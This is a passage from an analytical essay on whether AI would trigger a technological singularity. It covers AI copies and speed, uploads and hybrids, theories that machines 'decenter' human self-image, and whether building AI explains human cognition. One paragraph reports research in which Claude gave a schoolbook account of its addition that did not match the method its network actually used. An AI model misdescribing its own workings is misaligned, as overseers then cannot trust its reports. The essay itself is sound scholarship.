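Bostrom argues that copies could be better than an equal number of people. They could share one goal and so avoid the conflicts of human organisations. In a passage that AI Impacts republished, he also imagines a billion copies that pool their memories every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has learned. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* also lists cooperation and the transfer of skills among the strengths of digital minds. However, the uniformity that helps copies cooperate could also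 give them the same blind spots, so a company would have to train or instruct them differently from one another to get the benefit of many minds.

AI could also think faster than people. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The difference in thinking speed could be much smaller, because the brain uses billions of neurons at once and a processor may need a great many cycles to do what a network of neurons does in one step. But where the software allows it, a company could run 5,800 copies at ten times human speed instead of 58,000 at human speed. Each copy would then do a year's thinking in about five weeks, though experiments would still take as long as they do now.

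Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's argument that if computing speed doubles every two years of research, and human-level AI systems do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. All the periods together add up to only four years. No biological route offers comparable hyperbolic growth, because a cleverer child does not grow up any faster. However, the argument assumes that designing faster computers consists entirely of thinking, with no time spent building factories or testing chips.

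These advantages multiply an ability that the software must already have. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever arrive at a human insight. He called a merely faster mind "weakly superhuman" and thought the important change would come from deeper minds. The case for AI therefore assumes that software can do real research, including choosing problems and noticing when a result is wrong. If it can't, thousands of fast copies will make few discoveries despite doing a great deal of work.

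### The case for another route, or a mixed one

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they could build human-level AI. He expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by these "uploads", who would reproduce quickly and cheaply. Wages would fall while total wealth rose. This scenario includes the fast copying that makes AI a plausible trigger for the singularity, but it doesn't require AI.

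Bostrom also gives a reason to take emulation seriously. In a contribution to Edge, he wrote that approaches inspired by biology seem more certain to succeed eventually, since researchers can take the brain apart piece by piece, while the path to AI seemed less clear to him. But emulation could be more certain to succeed and still arrive later, and it seems far behind, with less than a millionth of a human brain mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues partly credit AI tools for the falling cost of mapping neurons. Much better AI might therefore lead to emulation, in which case AI would still have come first.

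*A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* presents Bostrom's view that biological enhancement might produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself, and that smarter people could then speed up work on AI or emulation. This is reasonable, but those people would have to be born soon to influence a machine that arrives in the 2040s.

A merger of humans and machines, which Kurzweil expects by the mid-2040s, is a more serious alternative because it could grow out of the way people already use AI. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper that maps natural and artificial forms of cognition, calls human–AI hybrids a promising frontier with large regions still unexplored. This suggests that hybrids could take many forms, but not that they would improve quickly. Hutter argues that they could improve quickly only by becoming less human. Because a biological brain has limited capacity, only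 the artificial part of an augmented brain would keep growing, and it would eventually make the biological part superfluous. If he is right, Kurzweil's merger is a gradual form of the AI route.

Vinge defined amplification so broadly that it includes every improvement in people's access to information. By that definition, an engineer who directs a group of AI systems is an amplified human, and the feedback loop would begin as a mix of human amplification and AI. It would become an AI route as the systems took over more of the decisions that now require the engineer.

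## How thinking machines would change humanity's view of itself

The other reason people give for expecting AI to trigger the singularity is that thinking machines would change how humanity sees itself. This reason has little to do with copying and speed, which explain why software might accelerate technology. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) examines how individuals, rather than humanity as a whole, come to know themselves through fitness trackers and chatbots.

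### From three blows to four

Sigmund Freud gave the idea that discoveries humble humanity its standard form. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, he wrote that scientific research had badly wounded humanity's self-love three times (Freud, 1917). Copernicus delivered the cosmological blow to the belief that the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe, which people had taken as a sign that they were its masters. Darwin delivered the biological blow by showing that people came from animals. They had denied that animals could reason, and had claimed an immortal soul and divine descent for themselves. Psychoanalysis delivered the psychological blow, which Freud thought was the most painful, that much of mental life is unconscious and so the ego "is not master in its own house".

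Freud wrote the essay to explain that people resisted psychoanalysis because it hurt their pride. The list was convenient for him because it put his own field next to astronomy and evolutionary biology and let him treat disagreement as a symptom of hurt pride.

The historian Bruce Mazlish extended the list to machines in a 1967 essay and later in his book *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993). He described Freud's blows as removing supposed breaks, or discontinuities, between humans and the rest of nature. Mazlish thought that people would also have to give up the remaining break, between humans and machines, because humans had evolved together with their tools and the same scientific concepts could explain how both worked.

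Floridi's "fourth revolution" is the best-known version today. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier* (2008), he wrote that people were slowly accepting that they might be "informational organisms among many agents", sharing an environment with clever artefacts and not so different from them. He credits this revolution to the mathematician Alan Turing. In the chapter *The Fourth Revolution in our Self-Understanding* (2014), he explained that science can change how people understand both the world and themselves, and that Copernicus probably meant to change only how they understood the world.

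Floridi's version doesn't need intelligent machines. The philosopher John Searle criticised Floridi's book in 2014, and Floridi replied in *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution* that he meant everyday devices, which do more and more tasks better than people although they are "no cleverer than a toaster". Such devices succeed largely because people have adapted the world to them. For example, a robot can find the right box in a warehouse without knowing what a box is, because every box has a barcode.

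In *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026), Cambria, Mao and four colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, rely much more on what the machines can do. They define "cognitive decentering" as the displacement of humans from the perceived apex of intelligence, and say it does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Their evidence is that machines now do tasks people once thought only humans could do. AlphaFold takes hours to predict protein structures that human teams would have needed months or years to work out, AlphaGo and its successors beat professional players at a game that seemed to require human intuition, and language models write stories and poems.

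If Floridi is right, machines began to change humanity's self-image decades ago without being intelligent, and civilisation has so far absorbed the change without a break in its history. His theory supports the claim that computing changes how people see themselves, but gives little reason to expect the change to be explosive. Cambria and colleagues come closer to step 1 of the argument, in which machines acquire what humans thought set them apart. But they say they avoid claiming broad "cognitive superiority" and mean only strong performance on tasks under specified conditions. Their conclusion is partly a forecast, because a machine could do well at many tasks without displacing humans from the apex of intelligence.

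### What Copernicus did to human pride

All these lists begin with Copernicus, but the historical evidence that he lowered humanity's standing is surprisingly poor. Danielson (2001) argues in *The great Copernican cliché* that hardly anyone before Copernicus considered the centre of the universe a place of honour. In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall towards the centre because it is their natural place, and earth is the heaviest of the four elements. The coarsest matter therefore collects at the centre, while the purest is furthest away, in the heavens. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides wrote that the parts of the universe grow darker and more inert the closer they are to the centre. Dante placed Satan at the exact midpoint, frozen in ice. Even Pico della Mirandola, in a work later known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, called the human dwelling place "the excrementary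 and filthy parts of the lower world".

Early supporters of Copernicus could therefore present his theory as raising the Earth's status. Galileo wrote that the Earth was not "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect" and that it joined in the dance of the stars. Kepler thought God had made humans to contemplate the universe, and that they needed a moving observatory to do so. He felt rather sorry for the inhabitants of Jupiter and supposed they had received extra moons as a consolation. In 1640, the English Copernican John Wilkins was still answering opponents who said the Earth must be at the centre because it was too vile to be anywhere else.

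Danielson traces the modern story that Copernicus humbled human vanity back only to about the 1650s. The French popularizer Fontenelle was its most influential early teller, and by Goethe's time it was the standard account. Danielson admits that he cannot fully explain the change, but he suspects that people began to see the centre of the universe as a place of honour once the sun occupied it, and then assumed it had always been one. He also suspects modern writers like the story because it makes them look wiser than their ancestors.

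His evidence about medieval writers is much stronger than these guesses about motives. He is also arguing for a cause, since he wants to reopen the question of whether humans have a special place in the cosmos. But he quotes authors from several religions and centuries, and he acknowledges that another historian claims to have found one major medieval exception, the tenth-century theologian Saadia Gaon.

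If Danielson is right, Freud's first blow did not follow directly from Copernicus's astronomy. The same discovery raised humanity's status for Galileo and lowered it for Fontenelle. The myth that Copernicus dethroned humanity may still have made people who later believed it feel dethroned. But an advocate of the fourth revolution cannot infer from a new machine ability alone that people will think less of themselves. Their reaction will also depend on what they already valued and how others interpret the machine for them.

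### Do people base their special status on intelligence?

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument assume that humans base their special status on an ability such as intelligence, that they believe machines have it, and that they then revise their self-image instead of redrawing the boundary between humans and machines. Turing discussed the first assumption in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He considered the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He thought it too weak to need refuting and suggested consoling the people who felt it. He guessed that it would appeal most to intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than other people do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it.

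Intellectuals wrote all of the literature on decentering, which is a good reason to read it with care. Cambria and colleagues call intelligence "a core attribute intimately tied to human identity". This is probably true of how academics see themselves, but less clearly true of people who think humans are special because God made them in his image, or because they love their children. Humanity has never had just one view of itself. By Freud's own account, people separated themselves from animals by claiming a soul and divine descent as well as reason. He also remarked that children see no gulf between themselves and animals, and that societies with totems trace their ancestry to animals without embarrassment.

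Psychological research gives some support to these doubts. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger or fear. According to research summarized in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, people expect some agency from machines, because planning and computing are what machines are for, but they consider the ability to feel a defining feature of humanity and think machines inherently lack it.

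So the first assumption is partly true. People do count reasoning and language among the things that make them human, but feeling seems to do more to separate them from machines. Cambria and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out, so they may have described a serious challenge to one source of human pride but missed the source that most people care about more.

### What people believe about the machines

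In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and inanimate objects. On average, they rated the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, and low in experience. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a more favorable view of the machines. His 529 participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but below human adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. Participants attributed similar minds to ChatGPT whether they read a news story that described it in human terms or one that described it as a computer.

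One group put AI systems below ants and the other put ChatGPT above all animals, but the studies measured different things. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* combined planning with acting and averaged across many kinds of AI, while Stone asked about thinking and about one chatbot. The ChatGPT of that period mostly responded to questions rather than acting on its own, as an ant does when it looks for food, so people could easily consider it clever without considering it much of an agent. These answers may be out of date, because AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own.

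Both groups agreed that machines feel very little. A survey of 300 US adults by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in 2024, is compatible with this, even though about two-thirds of respondents attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. That figure includes everyone who answered above the very bottom of a 100-point scale. It therefore counts people who think there is a small chance that a chatbot feels something, and they could also rate its capacity for pain as close to a rock's. The survey shows that most people do not rule out machine consciousness, which is much weaker than believing in it.

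In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note that the public's beliefs about machine experience often diverge from expert opinion and are distinct from beliefs about machine intelligence. These studies suggest that people have begun to attribute thinking to machines, but mostly not feeling. Since people regard feeling as more distinctively human, AI could improve a great deal without threatening what they value most.

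### Moving the boundary

Computer scientists have complained for decades that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Larry Tesler, who helped develop the modern computer interface, defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Many people regarded it as a test of intellect until the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. After that, it was easy to say that the machine had only searched through a lot of moves.

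People who deny that a chess-playing machine is intelligent may be protecting their pride, but they may also have learned something about chess. If a machine that can do nothing else can play at championship level, then chess requires less general intelligence than it seemed to, and it is reasonable to stop calling the machine intelligent.

AI researchers have changed their minds about intelligence too. Cambria and colleagues recall that early researchers considered reasoning the highest form of intelligence and tried to build it from logical rules. They illustrate what this left out by asking which of two absurd worlds is more plausible, one where all cats are male and all dogs are female, or one where the reverse is true. Logic cannot settle the question, but they say that most men in Western culture immediately find the second world more natural because their idea of a dog is closer to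 their idea of a man. Neural networks are good at detecting this kind of resemblance, so a person who had decided that intuition, rather than logic, separates humans from machines would have to revise that view again.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether people behave like this. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they drew up a list of 20 human traits. Humans share ten of these with AI, such as using logic and language, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. Two hundred people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

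Santoro and Monin then divided about 800 other people into two groups. One read an article about the AI revolution, and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each of the 20 traits was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. In a further experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce this effect. The project had five studies with 5,111 participants in total.

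The result matched only half of what the researchers had predicted. They expected people to downgrade the traits that machines share, but participants saw logic and language as just as essential to being human as before, and morality, personality and relationships as more so. This is some evidence against the assumption that people accept a lower position for humans when machines catch up.

Participants gave their ratings just after reading an article, so the effect might have faded by the next day. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They don't know whether people who now use such systems routinely still feel threatened by them. Chatbots can also now tell jokes and keep up a consistent personality, so a new group of participants might well move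 some of the ten distinctive traits to the shared column.

In a later experiment, reported in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found that after exposure to language models, people rated their own minds more highly but considered the attributes of a mind less unique to humans. This is compatible with Santoro and Monin's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as having lungs is. The theory of decentering predicts the fall in perceived uniqueness but not the rise in self-rating, since a blow to human pride should hardly improve people's opinion of their own minds.

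People also defend the boundary by thinking less of what machines produce. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants. Participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI, because they found it less creative and felt less awe. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative, a belief that the AI-labeled art appeared to contradict.

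This behaviour fits the account of Cambria and colleagues, who borrow from Freud to describe how people defend themselves against AI by either dismissing it as a mere tool or imagining it as a rival super-agent. However, if both indifference and alarm are signs of a psychological wound, it is hard to say how an unwounded person would react. The experiments are more useful than this diagnosis because their results could have been different.

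The experiments suggest that people will fall back on feeling, morality and relationships as what sets humans apart. They may be able to hold this view for a long time, because no public contest can settle whether a machine feels love as clearly as Kasparov's defeat settled a chess match. If people eventually give up this distinction too, it will probably be because they have grown used to the machines, not because of a new record on some test. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more subjective experience to it, although the survey cannot show whether using it changed their minds.

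### From self-image to institutions

In step 3 of the argument, a new self-image remakes civilisation. To do that, it has to change what courts, churches, employers and schools do, as well as people's opinions.

Thinking machines seem likely to challenge humanity's view of itself most directly through the law, because many legal rights belong only to humans. In national surveys of US adults between 2021 and 2023, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that about one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient, and that 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. A society that acted on these views would have to rethink property, because companies own AI systems, and perhaps voting, because companies could create more voters by copying those systems.

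So far, legislators who have addressed the question have mostly defended the old boundary. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that bar legal personhood for AI. The law also does not depend closely on humanity's self-image. Corporations have been legal persons for centuries, though nobody supposes that they have feelings. The closest precedent, the treatment of animals, offers the argument little support. Most legal systems still treat animals as property more than 160 years after Darwin argued that they are related to humans, and Britain passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, well before he published.

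People may be quicker to hold machines responsible than to give them rights. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants considered a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, even though they thought AI felt little. Courts will have to decide who pays when such a car hits someone, but they don't need a new theory of human nature to do so.

A change in humanity's self-image should be easiest to see in religious institutions, because they explicitly state what they believe humans are. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. It begins from the Christian tradition that intelligence is an essential part of being made in the image of God, a belief that intelligent machines might seem to challenge. The note describes human intelligence as embodied, relational and open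 to truth, and AI as a product of this intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It also states that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements.

A critic could call this moving the boundary. A Catholic could answer that the Church never based human dignity on test scores, which is somewhat persuasive because the doctrine that humans are made in God's image is far older than computers. Either way, the Church has responded to AI by restating its existing view of humanity and has not announced a new one. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI poses challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour.

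A new self-image could change what people reward at work and in education. Monin expects employers to value interpersonal skills more, and thinks teachers and caregivers might gain respect and pay relative to lawyers and financial analysts. Cambria and colleagues want schools to emphasise creativity, critical reasoning and thinking about one's own thinking. But cognitive skills still commanded high status and pay when Simmons wrote in 2023, and a later rise in caregivers' pay could simply mean that machines had made other skills cheap, rather than that people saw themselves differently.

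Thinking machines could also make people think less of each other. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people attribute a humanlike mind to machines that have social and emotional skills, and then judge other people, including employees, to be less human. Their standard for people shifts towards their lower standard for machines, and participants treat people worse as a result. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that humans could not have. Jacobs and colleagues found that people came to think more highly of their own minds, so the harm may fall mainly on others. A manager who uses a friendly chatbot all day might become less patient with her staff while keeping a high opinion of herself. This would affect many workplaces, but it would be a much smaller change than a break in human history.

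### How long earlier changes took

Copernicus published in 1543, but the earliest examples Danielson gives of writers saying he humbled human pride come more than a century later, about twenty years after the Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633. Institutions took longer still. The Catholic Church put Copernicus's book on its index of forbidden books in 1616 and did not drop it until the 1835 edition. Freud was aware of the delay and dated the first blow to when the theory "achieved general recognition".

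Darwin's theory spread faster. He published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and the biologist Thomas Huxley debated it with the Bishop of Oxford the following year. Freud wrote in 1917 as though the matter were settled, but he overestimated the general public's acceptance. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37 per cent of US adults said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. Much of the population of a rich country has therefore refused for over 150 years to accept a less central place for humans, and this has not stopped biology, medicine or the economy from developing.

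Cambria and colleagues say that AI will change humanity's view of itself faster than earlier discoveries did, because nobody has to study it first. Few people ever looked through Galileo's telescope, whereas hundreds of millions use translation software, predictive text or chatbots. The argument is plausible, but the paper shows only that people come into contact with AI quickly. It has no data on how quickly their views are changing. A person can use a translation program every day for years without thinking any differently about humanity, as people did with pocket calculators.

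The answer also depends on the starting date. If the revolution began with Turing's paper in 1950, as Floridi's version suggests, it has lasted 76 years, longer than the time between Darwin's book and Freud's essay. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it is not yet four years old, and no earlier decentering had made much progress after four years. To measure the speed, researchers would have to ask comparable groups of people the same questions about human uniqueness over many years. Santoro and Monin's experiments show that a short text can shift people's answers, but the experiments cannot show how far a whole society's views have moved.

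Cambria and colleagues propose some measurements, such as how often people rely on AI when they are uncertain and whether long use erodes their skills. These would measure how much judgement people hand over to machines, but not how people see themselves. A doctor may accept a program's diagnosis because it is usually right and still think that only human lives have meaning.

### Does the new self-image come first?

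Even if humanity's self-image and its institutions both change, the new self-image may not be what changes the institutions. AI might first change how people work, learn and fight wars, and people might then adjust their ideas to the new conditions. Shanahan describes the Singularity this way. This objection is serious because the theorists of decentering mostly describe the same order of events.

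Freud wrote in his essay that humans first became dominant over the animals and only then, "not content with this supremacy", began to place a gulf between the animals' nature and their own. Floridi wrote in 2008 that technological changes in how people handle information had brought about the fourth revolution. Cambria and colleagues ask what would be left of human identity if AI outperformed humans in every cognitive domain, including ethical deliberation. By then, AI would already have transformed much of the economy, and the loss of a flattering self-image might be one of the smaller changes.

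There is also evidence that AI can affect politics in ways that have little to do with humanity's self-image, since workers can fear for their income without having any view about whether machines can think. According to Esade's *The invisible shift*, Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. Participants asked to imagine losing their job to a robot were more likely to say that immigrant workers should be the first to lose their jobs. Support for populist, anti-immigrant parties has also grown in the parts of Western Europe that use more AI, although regions differ in many other ways.

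Beliefs about human dignity influence what people allow machines to do, so the strict version of the reply, that self-image is only ever an effect, goes too far. These beliefs can speed up or slow down a change that began elsewhere. A hospital whose patients insist on a human doctor will introduce AI more slowly than one whose patients don't mind. But the experiments on boundary-moving suggest that this influence may often work against the Singularity. Participants in *Defending humankind* liked a picture less when they thought a machine had made it. If buyers, voters and judges react the same way, a threat to humanity's self-image would reduce the demand for thinking machines and delay their effects.

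## Whether building AI explains the human mind

A change in humanity's self-image seems unlikely to speed up technology and might slow it down. But self-understanding can also mean the science of mind, which is more directly connected to technology. If building AI taught people how their own minds work, they might learn to repair, improve or copy those minds, and better minds would invent things faster. This would be one of the routes that steps 1 to 3 leave out. It would work only if building an intelligence explains human intelligence and people could use the explanation to change themselves.

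### Understanding by building

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard had the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" written on it. People often quote it to argue that building AI can explain the mind, but Feynman claimed only that creating something is necessary for understanding it. Their argument requires the converse, that creating something is enough to understand it, which is often false. Brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

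The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a better reason in his book *Vehicles* (1984). He imagined small carts with light sensors connected to their motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the cart turns towards a lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, and someone watching might well call it aggressive. The builder chose every wire and so knows that just two produce this behaviour, but an observer who has to work backwards will probably guess at something far more complicated. Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention".

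Much early AI met that condition. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later wrote programs that were also psychological theories. They asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems and compared the transcripts with the steps of their program, the General Problem Solver. Each rule in the program was a claim about human thought, so a mismatch could show which claim was wrong.

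The argument therefore assumes that the builders understand how their machine works and that the machine works in the same way as a human mind. Its advocates rarely state either premise. Newell and Simon could take the first for granted and tested the second, but both are doubtful for today's AI.

### What the builders know

Engineers who build a language model by deep learning choose the general layout of a neural network, the training text, and a rule for adjusting the network's billions of numbers when it predicts the next piece of text badly. After trillions of predictions, the network can translate, argue and write code. Because the engineers did not specify how it should reason, they have to investigate how it does these things, much as a biologist studies an organism.

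The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any forethought, so people should be able to produce it much faster by using their intelligence. One method he suggests is to evolve AI systems through variation and selection. This is a fairly good reason to think that people can build AI, but it weakens the case that they would learn much about minds by doing so, because engineers who use a process like evolution can make a mind without understanding it.

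People who build AI do learn something about what learning requires. If a network that starts without any grammar acquires one from text, then text contains enough information for at least that kind of learner to do so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability still have to work out how trained networks produce their answers, which is the kind of work Braitenberg called uphill analysis. But they have much better tools than neuroscientists because software is so easy to change and test.

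### The same answer by a different method

Even if interpretability research fully explained how a language model works, researchers might still know little about the human mind, because different mechanisms can produce the same ability. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. For example, a clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal, so taking apart a quartz watch doesn't show how a pendulum clock works.

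A language model can give the same answer and explanation as a person but use a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum's approximate size while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

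*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms introduced by the vision scientist David Marr. Two systems can match at the computational level, meaning they solve the same problem, but differ at the algorithmic level, meaning they go through different steps. The paper's main example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Other researchers had converted the shapes into digits that stood for features such as type, size and colour, and found that language models did about as well as people. But in converting the shapes, the researchers had already picked out the features that matter, which may be a large part of what a person taking the test has to do.

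Shah and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare several models, and to disable parts of a model to find out which ones the human-like behaviour depends on. They also warn that the result can depend on which measurements researchers compare. For example, psychologists often assume that people take longer to read a word when a language model assigns it a low probability. Larger models are usually better at language than smaller ones, but they do not necessarily predict reading times better. This suggests that becoming more capable does not always make a model more human-like.

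Multiple realisability shows only that machines and brains could work differently. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, yet both focus light through a lens onto a retina, because there are few ways to form a sharp image. If there are also only a few good ways to think, engineers could arrive at the brain's methods without intending to.

### Networks that predict brain activity

Neuroscientists look for such similarities by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They fit a formula that predicts the brain recordings from the network's internal activity, then test it on pictures or sentences they didn't use for the fitting. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues did this with recordings from monkeys. They had optimised their network to recognise objects, not to imitate neurons, but it predicted about half of the predictable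 variation in the activity of a brain region that responds to objects.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar result for language in 2021. They compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people who were reading or listening. On some datasets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, which suggests that the brain may predict upcoming words when it processes language.

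These scores can exaggerate the similarity, because a formula with thousands of inputs can use almost anything that varies with brain activity. In a 2024 reanalysis, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found that some earlier tests had used held-back sentences that came close in time to the training sentences. In those tests, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. Vision networks can also rely on different cues than people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always went by the shape, while a standard network went by the texture about four times out of five.

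Networks and brains probably share some representations, especially in vision, but a high similarity score doesn't show that both use them in the same way. A monkey's visual cortex and a network could both contain information about an object's shape, even if only the monkey relies on it.

### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious attempt to match human behaviour is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on text versions of 160 experiments, which contained about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of that number.

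The table gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice a person actually made. (The percentages are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
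| A gambling task with three options, where similar training tasks had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 19% | 15% | no model available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. It also reproduced differences between people. In the "two-step task", a participant looks for treasure by choosing one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet. Some people repeat the choice that last led to treasure, others work out which ship is more likely to reach the better planet, and many do a bit of both. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its runs showed the same range of strategies. Centaur predicted 64 per cent of people's choices correctly but only 35 per cent of an artificial agent's, so it had learned something specific to human behaviour.

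Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts human behaviour well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it proposes no mechanisms of cognition, and so leads towards a unified model of behaviour rather than a unified theory of the mind. A tide table, for example, predicts high water without explaining the tides. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test where people usually manage about seven. A theory of human memory should explain why people forget, so this failure matters more than a few extra points of accuracy would.

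*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concentrates on the two-step task. It scores how far a model has the structures that theories of human learning propose and how far it merely produces the same results, then compares the scores. The mixture of strategies in Centaur's choices counts as a match in results. The comparison is sensible, but the structural scores require judgement, and researchers who hold another theory of learning would score different structures.

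A simpler reason not to treat Centaur as evidence that building intelligence explains people is that its developers trained it on human choices until it resembled humans. Most of the knowledge went from psychology into the machine, so the resemblance does not show that machines naturally come to think as people do.

Centaur predicts human behaviour better than the specialised models do, which shows that behaviour contains patterns those models miss. In a case study, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple psychological model predicted badly, and used them to improve the simple model. The improved version combined two rules of thumb, and a psychologist could understand it. Psychologists can use Centaur in this way to find where their theories fail, but they still have to work out why.

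Its evidence is also limited to situations that researchers can describe in words. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), a review that argues for more lifelike experiments, cites a study in which people's moral judgements about a runaway trolley changed dramatically when they faced the dilemma in virtual reality instead of reading about it. A model that predicts every written answer could still be wrong about what people would do.

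### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Linguists have argued more fiercely than psychologists about what AI reveals, because language models bear on one of their oldest disputes. Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little language, and too little of the right kind, to work out its grammar by general learning alone, so they must be born with constraints on what a human language can be like. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models learn grammar from text without built-in grammatical principles, so such principles cannot be necessary.

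Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in *The New York Times* that year that these models learn impossible languages, ones no human could acquire, as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing from their success about what is distinctive about human language. This is a version of the argument from multiple realisability, but unlike most versions, it yields a testable prediction.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether a language model learns "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on ordinary English and on several impossible versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others moved the marker for a verb's ending exactly four words to the right, a counting rule that no known human language uses. The models learned ordinary English more readily than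 the impossible versions. However, the gap was much smaller for the counting rules than for random shuffling, and the counting rules are the more interesting cases because they are perfectly regular. When Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tested more languages and kinds of change, GPT-2 mostly learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily.

The size of the training data is also a problem for Piantadosi's argument. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as many. Chomsky's argument was about learning from limited experience, so a model trained on far more language than a child hears doesn't refute it. Researchers in the BabyLM challenge are trying to close this gap by training models on about as much language as a child hears. Shah and colleagues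 think controlled changes to training like this give better evidence than a similarity between a model's learning curve and a child's.

Piantadosi's argument defeats the strongest claim, that no general learner could acquire grammar from examples. Many linguists once found that claim plausible, so this is a real contribution by AI to the study of people. But it only removes an argument for inborn grammar. Children might still be born with grammar, even if a general learner can acquire it from examples.

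### Decoys

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, think that treating AI systems as theories of mind does active harm. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, and they want psychologists to use AI's concepts, proofs and simulations when they build theories. What they reject is the inference that because cognition is computation, engineers can soon build it.

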